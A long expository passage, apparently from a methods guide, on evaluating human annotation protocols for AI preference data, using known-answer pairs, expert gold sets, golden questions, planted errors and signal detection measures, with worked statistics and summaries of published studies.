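When both versions have the same content, neither choice is wrong. To find out whether a cue leads annotators to the wrong response, a team needs pairs like the one about February 1900, in which the longer answer is incorrect, along with comparable pairs in which it is correct. The results might look like this:

| | Accuracy when the longer answer is correct | Accuracy when the shorter answer is correct | Difference |
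|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol | 95% | 15% | 80 points |
| New protocol | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Annotators who ignore length should do equally well in both columns if the pairs are equally hard. The difference in accuracy between the columns therefore measures how much annotators rely on length, and in the shared-cue model it equals s. The team should look at both columns, because the new protocol made annotators less accurate on the pairs where length had been helping them. A test set with too few short correct answers could therefore make a successful change look like a failure.

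Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. They had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality by prompting for more or less depth, precision and nuance. Lawyers who compared two documents at a time favored the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When lawyers instead scored each document against a detailed list of criteria, the one meant to be better scored higher 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Pairwise comparison also took less than half as long.

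But the better documents were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse document to reverse which of the two was longer, and returning lawyers judged the new pairs. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. If so, a share above one half means that the lawyers usually preferred the worse document when it was longer.

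Good legal work often has to cover exceptions and competing readings, which takes space, so Yang and colleagues don't conclude that the lawyers were biased. The regenerated documents may also have improved as they got longer. The result still weakens the case for pairwise comparison, which may be faster partly because lawyers use length as a shortcut. The reversed pairs tested only the pairwise protocol, so they don't show whether scoring against criteria would have made the lawyers rely less on length.

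*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors, so it tested having them rate several dimensions separately instead of giving one overall score. This made language models significantly better judges, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations. Asking people about accuracy separately may not be enough if they don't check the facts.

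### What inconsistent annotators reveal

A team might look for annotators who follow cues by finding people who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found many such contradictions. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. Across prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

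The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as less harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators therefore raised the average ratings. It also reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, probably mostly from harmless to harmful. The link between inconsistency and leniency may be partly mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

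The reactor example suggests that some annotators respond to surface wording, and the test could reveal this because the wording changed between the two ratings. If a cue stays the same in both ratings, an annotator who follows it will be consistent. The paper similarly notes that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every consistency check while measuring the wrong thing. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore leave a higher proportion of people who always pick the longer response.

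Repeated items can still help if the team moves the cue from one response to the other. It could show a pair with headings in the first response and, some days later, the same pair with headings in the second. An annotator who follows the headings will switch responses, while one who judges the content should mostly make the same choice. An annotator who chooses at random will also switch about half the time, so the team needs some unchanged repeats for comparison.

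### Less reliance without more accuracy

Annotators can rely less on length without labeling more accurately. In the table above, the new protocol cut the difference from 80 points to 20. If the longer answer is correct in 60% of the team's real pairs, overall accuracy rises from 63% to 72%. But suppose the new protocol were so tiring that annotators guessed whenever they didn't go by length. They would be right on 60% of the pairs where the longer answer is correct and 40% of those where the shorter one is. The difference would still be 20 points, but overall accuracy would fall to 52%.

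If the team strips out headings and bold text, annotators may switch to another cue, such as length or a confident tone. A regression that includes those cues may show the switch, and an automatic search like the one by Movva and colleagues might find a cue nobody had thought of. Neither method can establish accuracy without a sound measure of quality, and Movva and colleagues think the text representations behind their search are unlikely to encode correctness at all. Pairs with known answers measure accuracy directly, but only on the kinds of conflict the team built into them, so a team that tests only length could miss new mistakes caused by tone.

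### When length and format deserve to count

One objection to all these measurements is that length and formatting are not always superficial. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a longer explanation may answer the reader's next question. LMSYS considered it natural that style affects votes, because people care how a model expresses itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues do not expect an ideal reward model to be unaffected by formatting either. They compare how often each model prefers the formatted version with how often people do.

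Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, although preferences across the whole dataset strongly favor lists. A protocol that removed all influence of formatting would lose information about what both groups prefer.

Some reliance on a cue can be appropriate, so a team has to decide beforehand what its labels should measure. If the labels should record which response users prefer overall, a modest preference for lists may be legitimate when two answers are equally correct. Choosing the longer response is much harder to defend when the extra text contains a false claim. Someone who asks how many days February had in 1900 may like headings and bullet points, but a well-formatted answer of 29 is no use to them because the month had 28.

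## Testing a protocol against expert-adjudicated answers

Anyone can look up how many days February had in 1900, so a team can mark an annotator's choice on that pair right or wrong without an expert, but most pairs take more work to judge. To build a gold set, people other than the annotators under test work out the correct label for each item in advance. Adjudication is how they settle conflicting labels. With a gold set, a team can compare the accuracy of two protocols instead of inferring it from agreement.

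The comparison depends on the accuracy of the answer key, and the pattern of the key's mistakes can matter more than their number. In the shared-cue example, a protocol change that cut reliance on length from 0.8 to 0.2 raised accuracy from 63% to 72%. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of the pairs. If those mistakes are random, the measured gain is still 7.2 points. But if the experts chose the longer response in every one of those pairs when the shorter one was correct, both protocols score 70% and the measured gain is zero.

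### Building the key

The items should be a random sample of what the annotators will label. If pairs with a short correct answer are rare, the team can include extra ones and give them less weight in the overall accuracy. The experts then label the items without seeing one another's labels or those from either protocol, because seeing those labels could anchor them.

*DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research agents, follows most of this procedure. In 3,695 cases, ten annotators with PhD-level training judged whether a report met a specific criterion. Two annotators judged each case without seeing each other's labels or the AI judges' verdicts, and a third person settled disagreements by going back to the relevant passages. An adjudicator who sees only disagreements cannot catch a mistake that the first two share, so the adjudicator should also check a random sample of the agreed labels.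 If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the agreed labels are wrong.

For these checks, experts need evidence, not just a second impression. They can run code, redo a calculation or find the source for a claim, and they should record what they found. A note that 1900 is not divisible by 400 lets anyone verify the label for the February pair, whereas "the second answer is more careful" does not.

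The team should also keep the experts' original labels. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognize risks, three people labeled each item. All three agreed on 165 items, two agreed on 67, and all three differed on 11. Reviewers assigned final labels to the unresolved items but stored those labels separately, so readers can tell which answers were hard to settle.

Some items have no answer that experts can defend. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares AI judges, set its adjudication rules before labeling began and counted undecidable items separately. Compared with the original benchmark labels, its human decisions on disputed items widened one judge's accuracy lead over the other by 1.7 points on one benchmark and 3.3 on another. The mistakes in the original labels had therefore affected the two judges unequally.

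Dropping every contested item is simpler but can remove the cases that matter. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether language models apply a user's stored preferences in the right contexts, kept only the items on which three annotators were unanimous. The excluded cases included formatting styles that some annotators found readable and others thought out of place in formal writing. Excluding such cases leaves a benchmark with clear answers, but a team testing a protocol meant to change how annotators treat formatting would lose many of its most informative pairs. The team should report how many items the experts could not settle and how often the two protocols produced different labels for those items.

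### Comparing two protocols

The team should assign annotators to the protocols at random and give both groups the same items. Each annotator should use only one protocol, since someone who has learned to check facts under the new instructions may keep doing so under the old ones. The two groups should cost the same. If the team can buy three labels under the new protocol for the price of five under the old one, it should compare a majority of three new labels with a majority of five old ones. In the shared-cue example, the majority of three is right 79.7% of the time and the majority of five 61.0%, so the new protocol is worth its higher price per label.

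*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a new interface for preference labeling by comparing annotators' choices with existing labels. The interface breaks each response into separate claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two responses. In a study with 160 crowdworkers, accuracy was 4.7% higher than with the usual side-by-side text, and 6.4% higher among people who were unsure of their answer. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. However, the labels used to measure accuracy came from earlier crowdworkers, who had labeled the HH-RLHF dataset from ordinary text. If those crowdworkers had favored a confident tone, for example, an annotator who ignored tone would be scored as less accurate. The study shows that the interface increased agreement with earlier crowdworkers, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with checked answers.

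### How many labels and annotators

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, a team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent judgments under each protocol. For 63% and 72%, this gives 7.84 × (0.233 + 0.202) / 0.0081, or about 420.

The team needs fewer pairs if it uses the same ones under both protocols, because a pair that is hard under one protocol tends to be hard under the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. In the shared-cue example, only the new protocol's label is right on 22.8% of the pairs and only the old one's on 13.8%, so the team needs about 350 pairs, each labeled once under each protocol. Real pairs differ in difficulty for many other reasons, so the reduction could be larger.

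Clustering pushes the number up. Forty labels from one careless person say less about a protocol than forty labels from forty people. If each annotator provides m labels, the team has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two labels from the same person. A ρ of 0.05 means that individual annotators' accuracy typically differs from the average by about ten points. With that value and no saving from shared items, the team needs:

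| Labels per annotator | Labels per protocol | Annotators per protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 420 |
| 10 | 610 | 61 |
| 40 | 1,240 | 31 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 25 |

With fewer than 21 annotators per protocol, no number of labels is enough. A group of eight, like the screened workers who rated summaries in the 2023 study, would be far too small.

The analysis has to take the clustering into account as well. A common choice is a mixed-effects logistic regression,

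log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × protocol + u + v

where P is the probability that a label is correct, u is how far the annotator is above or below average, and v does the same for the item. The coefficient β measures the effect of the protocol, and the team should report it with a confidence interval, converted into percentage points. An analysis that treats every label as independent will give an interval that is too narrow.

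### Showing raters an AI's evidence or its verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most informative comparison of this kind. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate, with varying amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The gold set had 1,918 sentences from real conversations. Three people from a separate pool of trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority rating became the gold answer. The researchers discarded a sentence if any of the three thought it contained nothing to check.

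The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, so Jain and colleagues focused on 280 for which its confidence was low and its accuracy was only 60.5%. They ran ten versions of the task, each with its own group of about 72 crowdworkers. Some groups saw only search results, or search results with quotes the AI selected as evidence. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

The last column of the table estimates how often two raters would agree, assuming that raters are independent and that the sentences within each of the two middle columns are equally hard. Real agreement would be higher because sentences differ in difficulty.

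| What raters saw | Accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 57% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 62% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 66% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right and worse than a coin toss when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned about this kind of over-reliance, in which a rater who gets a persuasive explanation along with the answer may defer to the AI. A team that went by the estimated agreement would choose to show the reasoning and verdict, although raters were correct more often when they saw only the evidence.

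There is strong evidence that showing raters the evidence, reasoning and verdict together made them less accurate when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001 in a model that allowed for differences between raters). When raters saw the verdict alone, the drop in accuracy on the AI's mistakes was not statistically significant. The benefit of showing only the evidence is less certain (p = 0.023), since the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help and one such result could easily be chance. With search results alone, accuracy was 68.7%, almost the same as with no help. Accuracy was lowest, at 64.9%, when the AI argued for both verdicts, but this was not significantly below the accuracy of unaided raters.

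The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with much larger groups from the same pool, unaided raters' accuracy on the full gold set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than no help. A team that tests a protocol on beginners should therefore test it again once its annotators have experience.

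### Games in which the researchers know the score

Researchers don't need experts if they build the task themselves and know the value of everything in it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared two short stretches of driving.

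Even with a known score, "better" can mean two things. For example, one path may collect a coin but lead away from the destination, while another earns nothing yet but leads straight there. The first path is better if judged by points collected so far, but the second is better if judged by the quality of decisions, because it loses less compared with the best possible play. The researchers scored the answers against both rules and tried several ways of moving people toward each. They assigned participants at random and included a control group in every experiment.

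| Change | Match with points collected (control → changed) | Match with quality of decisions (control → changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Display each path's value under the rule | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people to apply the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train them in one game, test them in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

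The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" When the researchers asked instead which path had better immediate outcomes, people relied more on points collected. When they asked which path reflected better decision-making, answers hardly changed, perhaps because people already tended to judge the decisions. In a version of the game with random teleports, a third wording significantly moved people toward the decision rule, although the researchers had designed it for a different rule. A team can't assume that new instructions will have the effect their author intended.

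These groups had nine or ten people each, except in the first experiment, which had about 40 per group. If ρ was 0.05, the 95% interval for the 10-point gain from rewording runs from about −1 to 22 points, not counting any precision gained by using the same paths in both groups. The 22-point gain from training toward points collected is large enough that its interval would still exclude zero under the same assumption. After the move to a new game, people trained on the decision rule endorsed their rule more strongly than the other trained group did (6.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it no better than the control group, so asking participants would not have been a good substitute for scoring them.

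### Golden questions as monitoring and incentive

A team can also check individual annotators by mixing items with known answers, called golden questions, into their everyday work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyze what happens when a company bases an annotator's bonus on these items. The company cannot see how carefully the annotator works, so it estimates this from n golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

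A more reliable test lets an annotator cut effort to just above the passing level without much risk of losing the bonus. In the model, this response means that the company's loss, compared with seeing the effort directly, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the loss by a factor of about 2.4. If annotators worked equally hard whatever the test, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially as n grew. Liu and colleagues suggest a few tens to a hundred questions, partly because annotators can game a system that has too few.

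They conclude that golden questions should have clear answers and look like the ordinary items. To test the second condition, they had 90 crowdworkers choose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which decided the bonus. For half of the crowdworkers, those two were ordinary pairs with clear answers. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Accuracy on the other seven pairs was as follows:

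| Type of golden question | Answered both correctly | Missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary pairs seem to distinguish careful annotators from careless ones somewhat better, though a difference of four points is weak evidence with 45 people in each half. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment does not show that the bonus made anyone more careful. Jain and colleagues tested that by offering unaided raters double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Accuracy on the difficult sentences was 68.9% with the offer and 67.3% without it, and the difference was not significant.

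To find questions with clear answers, Liu and colleagues pick the pairs that an existing reward model is most certain about, and suggest that experts then filter them. This filtering matters a lot if annotators may be following a cue such as length. A reward model that has learned to favor length will be most certain when the longer response is also better in other ways, so an annotator who always picks the longer response would pass all of those questions and collect the bonus. The golden questions should therefore include some where the shorter response is correct.

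Clear pairs are also easier than average by design, so accuracy on them overstates accuracy on the real task. A team needs a separate, representative gold set for comparing protocols, and it should keep that set out of training and feedback. Otherwise annotators may recognize the items, which would make the protocol they have used longest look better than it is.

### Objections to expert answer keys

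Experts often disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. If every pair had one correct label, the average expert could be right on at most 75% of them. Many of these disagreements may be matters of taste, but either way one expert's labels should not be treated as the correct answers.

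Jha also looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. For those pairs, switching the answer key from one group's labels to the other's would change which annotators were counted as wrong. Jha advises reporting who supplied the reference labels and keeping each person's labels. All three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points, so using an AI judge to settle the disagreement would not be neutral.

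Experts may also follow the same cues as the annotators. In *Feedback Forensics*, experts' choices were only slightly less related to verbosity than non-experts' choices. A team can test its experts the way it tests its annotators, with pairs in which the longer answer is sometimes wrong. If the new protocol seems to do worse on some pairs, the team can also have the experts recheck those pairs against sources.

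The problem is harder when experts faithfully apply written instructions that are wrong. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts write the standards, and a mostly separate group of experts builds the gold set. The second group's job is to apply the standards consistently, not redefine them. If the second group keeps disagreeing about a standard, the team revises it. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisors, likewise revises its guideline until agreement is stable before collecting most of its labels, with experts settling disagreements.

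Both procedures remove ambiguity and help produce consistent labels for a standard the team already trusts. They are less suited to testing the standard itself. If the guideline defines student engagement as raising one's hand, as in the earlier example, experts who follow it will put that definition into the key, and a protocol that teaches annotators to count raised hands will score close to 100%. If a team wants to compare two sets of instructions, the experts who write the key should see neither. They should answer the question the instructions are meant to address, such as whether the student was following the lesson or whether the response solved the user's problem.

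Jain and colleagues expect that as AI systems improve, it will be harder to collect expert labels good enough to test human raters. They also think there may already be no good way to collect them in some areas, such as moral reasoning.

### Questions without a single right answer

A more basic objection is that moral questions may not have a correct answer. In that case, the right check depends on what the annotators are meant to do.

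Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators (extension, evidence and authority) and argues that each calls for a different way of choosing annotators and checking their work.

Under extension, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases that its staff have no time to decide. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral is largely a matter of the developer's judgment. The developer's staff can write the answer key for such questions, because an annotator who disagrees with them is wrong by definition. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project worked mostly this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators.

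When annotations serve as evidence, they help the developer find something out. When that is a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, the right standard is an answer key that experts have checked against sources. Coyne also accepts agreement as a check here, arguing that convergence suggests a real standard. But agreement is not enough, because annotators can also converge on length, as the shared-cue example shows.

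Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive. Coyne advises against using either gold labels or agreement for such questions. The goal is to estimate the share of people who hold each view, so the annotators should be a representative sample, and the team should keep the percentages instead of reducing them to a majority label. Suppose 60% of the population finds a lyric offensive. Two people drawn at random will agree 52% of the time. If new instructions lead 90% of annotators to call it offensive, agreement rises to 82%, but the estimate is 30 points too high. To compare protocols, a team could survey a large representative sample about some of the items and measure how far each protocol's percentages are from the survey's. The survey needs neutral wording, because small changes in a question can shift the answers.

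When annotators serve as an authority, they decide the matter, much as a jury or a small legislature would. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on a politically controversial question or decline to answer. Annotators have this authority only if they are a randomly chosen or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their decision. No outside answer exists to score them against, but a team can still check whether the sample was representative, whether people understood how the developer would use their answers, and whether staff steered them. It could also put the same question to a second random sample to see how much the outcome depends on who takes part.

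Many preference labels mix these roles. The InstructGPT instructions asked annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that an annotator could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Some disagreement may come from this uncertainty. Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately and choosing annotators and checks to suit it. For the pair about February 1900, a team would then score the number of days against the calendar and survey users to find out how many like headings.

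## Testing a protocol with planted errors

Experts who build a gold set have to find the errors in each response, and they can miss some. A team can avoid much of this work by planting errors itself. It takes responses that experts consider sound, introduces one error into some of them, and mixes these with the unaltered ones. Annotators then work as usual, and the team counts how many of the planted errors, also called seeded errors, they catch.

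The flaw might be a wrong number, a citation of an article that doesn't exist or a bug in code. Everything else stays the same, including the length, headings and confident tone, so annotators can find the flaw only by checking the content. For example, an answer about leap years might correctly explain that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was one and 1900 was not. If the team changes 400 to 500, both examples still fit the rule, so an annotator who checks only the examples will miss the error.

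In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert 713 errors into research papers. Each error had to undermine one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial edits. They chose papers accepted by a leading conference to reduce the chance of genuine mistakes, because a model that found one instead of the planted error would have lost credit. They were testing language models, but the same precautions make sense with human annotators. Each annotator should also see only one version of a response, since anyone who sees both can find the error by comparing them.

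### Attention checks

Many projects already include faulty items, but only to check that annotators are reading. *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for evaluating translations, lets a team require that annotators score a translation above a deliberately bad one. It records passes and failures without telling the annotators and can then mark their work as accepted or rejected.

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) planted errors among language models' responses that trained annotators rated on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source text. They paired responses with the wrong prompts, reversed the word order within sentences or deleted up to a third of the characters. Annotators passed more than 97% of these checks, partly because the project had removed those who repeatedly failed. But anyone who reads a response will notice such damage, and agreement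 on the ordinary responses was low, with an average alpha of 0.28.

The low alpha doesn't prove that the annotators were bad at the task. Most responses were good, so most ratings were high, and all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time. A more expert team also rated 210 responses, and the ordinary annotators' ratings fell within the range of the experts' ratings 91% of the time. But an annotator who gave almost everything top marks could also do well on that measure, and the average correlation with the experts' ratings was only 0.33. Subtle planted errors would test more directly whether annotators can identify poor responses. The project's guidelines contain a suitable example, a summary of an email that moves a meeting from January 2 to January 3.

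### False alarms and d′

Annotators who flag every response as faulty will catch every planted error and agree perfectly with one another. The unaltered responses reveal this by showing how often annotators flag something that is fine.

Suppose annotators catch 60% of planted errors under the old protocol and wrongly flag 10% of the sound responses. Under the new protocol they catch 80% but wrongly flag 35%. They may have become better at recognizing errors or just more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations with a number called d′ ("d-prime").

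Signal detection theory assumes that every response seems suspicious to the annotator to some degree. This degree varies among both sound and flawed responses, but is higher on average for flawed ones. In the simplest version, it follows a normal curve for each group, with the same spread, and the annotator flags any response above a certain threshold. The distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is d′. An annotator who can't tell flawed responses from sound ones has a d′ of 0. Lowering the threshold raises both detection and false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

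The team can calculate d′ from the two rates:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The false-alarm rate gives the distance from the threshold to the center of the sound responses, and the detection rate gives the distance from the threshold to the center of the flawed responses. The formula combines these two distances.

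| | Detection | False alarms | z(detection) | z(false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 |
| New protocol | 80% | 35% | 0.84 | −0.39 | 1.23 |

The new protocol made annotators more willing to flag responses but worse at telling flawed responses from sound ones. If they had lowered their threshold for flagging under the old protocol until they caught 80% of the errors, as they did under the new one, they would have wrongly flagged 24% of the sound responses instead of 35%. False alarms matter a lot when errors are rare. If 100 of 1,000 real responses contain an error, annotators using the old protocol correctly flag 60 responses and wrongly flag 90. Under the new protocol, they correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 315, so the share of flags that are correct falls from 40% to 20%.

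The comparison relies on the two curves having the same spread, which the team can check by having annotators rate their suspicion on a scale instead of only flagging or passing each response. It also takes a lot of data. With 100 flawed and 100 sound responses under each protocol, a difference of 0.3 in d′ could easily be due to chance. Before the team counts a flag on an unaltered response as a false alarm, someone should check whether the annotator has found a real error that the experts missed.

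### Estimating how many errors annotators miss

Planted errors can also help a team estimate how many natural errors its responses contain. Suppose the team plants 40 errors in a batch, and annotators find 24 of them along with 30 natural ones. They found 60% of the planted errors. If they also found 60% of the natural errors, then

natural errors ≈ 30 × 40 / 24 = 50

and about 20 of them are still in the batch. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by releasing tagged fish and counting how many turn up in a later catch.

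With only 40 planted errors, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 41 to 67 for the total number of natural errors in the batch. The estimate also assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If annotators find 75% of natural errors, the batch had 40 natural errors and 10 remain, but if they find 40%, it had 75 and 45 remain.

A team can partly test this by breaking the errors down by type. Suppose annotators found 18 of 20 planted wrong numbers and 6 of 20 planted false citations. If the 30 natural errors they found were 27 wrong numbers and 3 false citations, the estimated total of natural errors becomes 27/0.9 + 3/0.3 = 40. If they found 15 of each, it becomes about 67.

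Planted errors can be more or less subtle than natural errors of the same type. To check for this, experts can thoroughly search a random sample of unaltered responses, and the team can compare how often annotators catch the natural errors the experts found with how often they catch the planted ones. Experts will also miss some of the hardest natural errors, so this check tends to overestimate the annotators' detection rate on natural errors.

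### Trials in medical peer review

Medical journals have used planted errors in large randomized trials of their own protocols. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. Some reviewers didn't see the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the names nor requiring signatures significantly improved detection, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

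Training only slightly improved reviewers' detection of planted errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or a control group. Over the course of the study, they sent everyone the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two.

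Agreement between reviewers would have been a poor measure of this problem, because two reviewers who miss the same error count as agreeing. If each reviewer finds 29% of the major errors, as on the first paper, and their misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss a given error 51% of the time. They will do so more often if some errors are harder to find than others.

Both trials counted only the errors that reviewers found, and neither included an unaltered paper. If training had led reviewers to complain about everything, detection would probably have risen and the training would have looked successful. Detection hardly changed, so this is not a serious problem for the main result. But the training might also have reduced unjustified complaints, and counting only detected errors would not have shown this.

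### Planted bugs in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known project of this kind in AI. Researchers at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

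Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each example but caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did. The models also reported many more nonexistent bugs than the contractors did. On natural bugs, people who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people alone and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone.

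McAleese and colleagues also measured how often contractors agreed when comparing two critiques of the same code. On ordinary code that had received low ratings, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better. They agreed considerably more when the code had an inserted bug and they could read a description of it, and they agreed most on whether a critique mentioned that bug. This agreement is easier to trust than most because the bug was real and the contractors knew what it was. But annotators don't get a description of the error in ordinary work, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would agree without one.

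The project also found errors on which annotators had agreed. OpenAI's training data included answers that one annotator had rated flawless. A second annotator working without help rated such answers much lower only 6% of the time. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with its critique found that the problem substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, and some critiques may have been persuasive but wrong, so the true difference is probably smaller.

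McAleese and colleagues list the difference between planted and natural bugs as a key limitation. The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average than the natural bugs in the comparison. But the comparison included only natural bugs that an annotator had already caught, so it left out the hardest ones. Planted bugs may therefore be harder or easier to find than the average natural bug.

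They also tried a test that was closer to preference labeling. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The errors were natural, not planted, and the contractors could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them choose correctly, because the critic could not spot these bugs. A protocol that helps annotators find planted errors may therefore not help them with the hardest real pairs.

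Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, used planted errors to compare ways of reviewing code. They inserted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs, into 12 small programs. The 29 participants, nearly all professional developers, reviewed some programs without help and others starting from a ChatGPT review.

| | Without help | Starting from ChatGPT's review |
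|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Median share of planted issues found | 50% | 50% |
| Different lines of code that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 |

Developers who had ChatGPT's review kept most of its comments and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They reported more issues and converged on the same parts of the code, but found no more of the planted issues. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers added few themselves. Two outside developers rated the planted issues more severe than the extra ones from ChatGPT. With only 24 reviews under each protocol, ChatGPT's review could still have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments.

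### When annotators start looking for planted errors

Annotators who come across a planted error may work differently afterward. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, the researchers replaced part of a translation with nonsense, such as "squirrels are never", and made the AI system leave it unhighlighted. Annotators accepted 84% of the system's highlights in the document just before such a check and 73% in the document just after it. The checks made them trust the system less, at least for a while, so their work near the checks was not quite typical of the protocol.

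Annotators may also learn which errors to expect. Training on inserted bugs similarly led CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. If annotators earn a bonus for catching planted wrong numbers, they may check every number and stop checking citations. A team can reduce this risk by planting errors rarely, varying their type and giving no feedback until the test is over.

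Annotators should also answer their usual question during the test. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in papers when asked to review them as a whole but did better when asked specifically for errors. The same may well be true of people. If annotators normally choose the better response but are told during the test to find the mistake, they may catch errors that they would miss in their real work.

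### Noticing an error and giving it the right weight

An annotator can notice a false claim and still prefer the response that contains it. The peer review trials show that detection and the final verdict can change separately. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' names found about as many weaknesses as the others, but their odds of recommending rejection were half as high (odds ratio 0.5, 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0).

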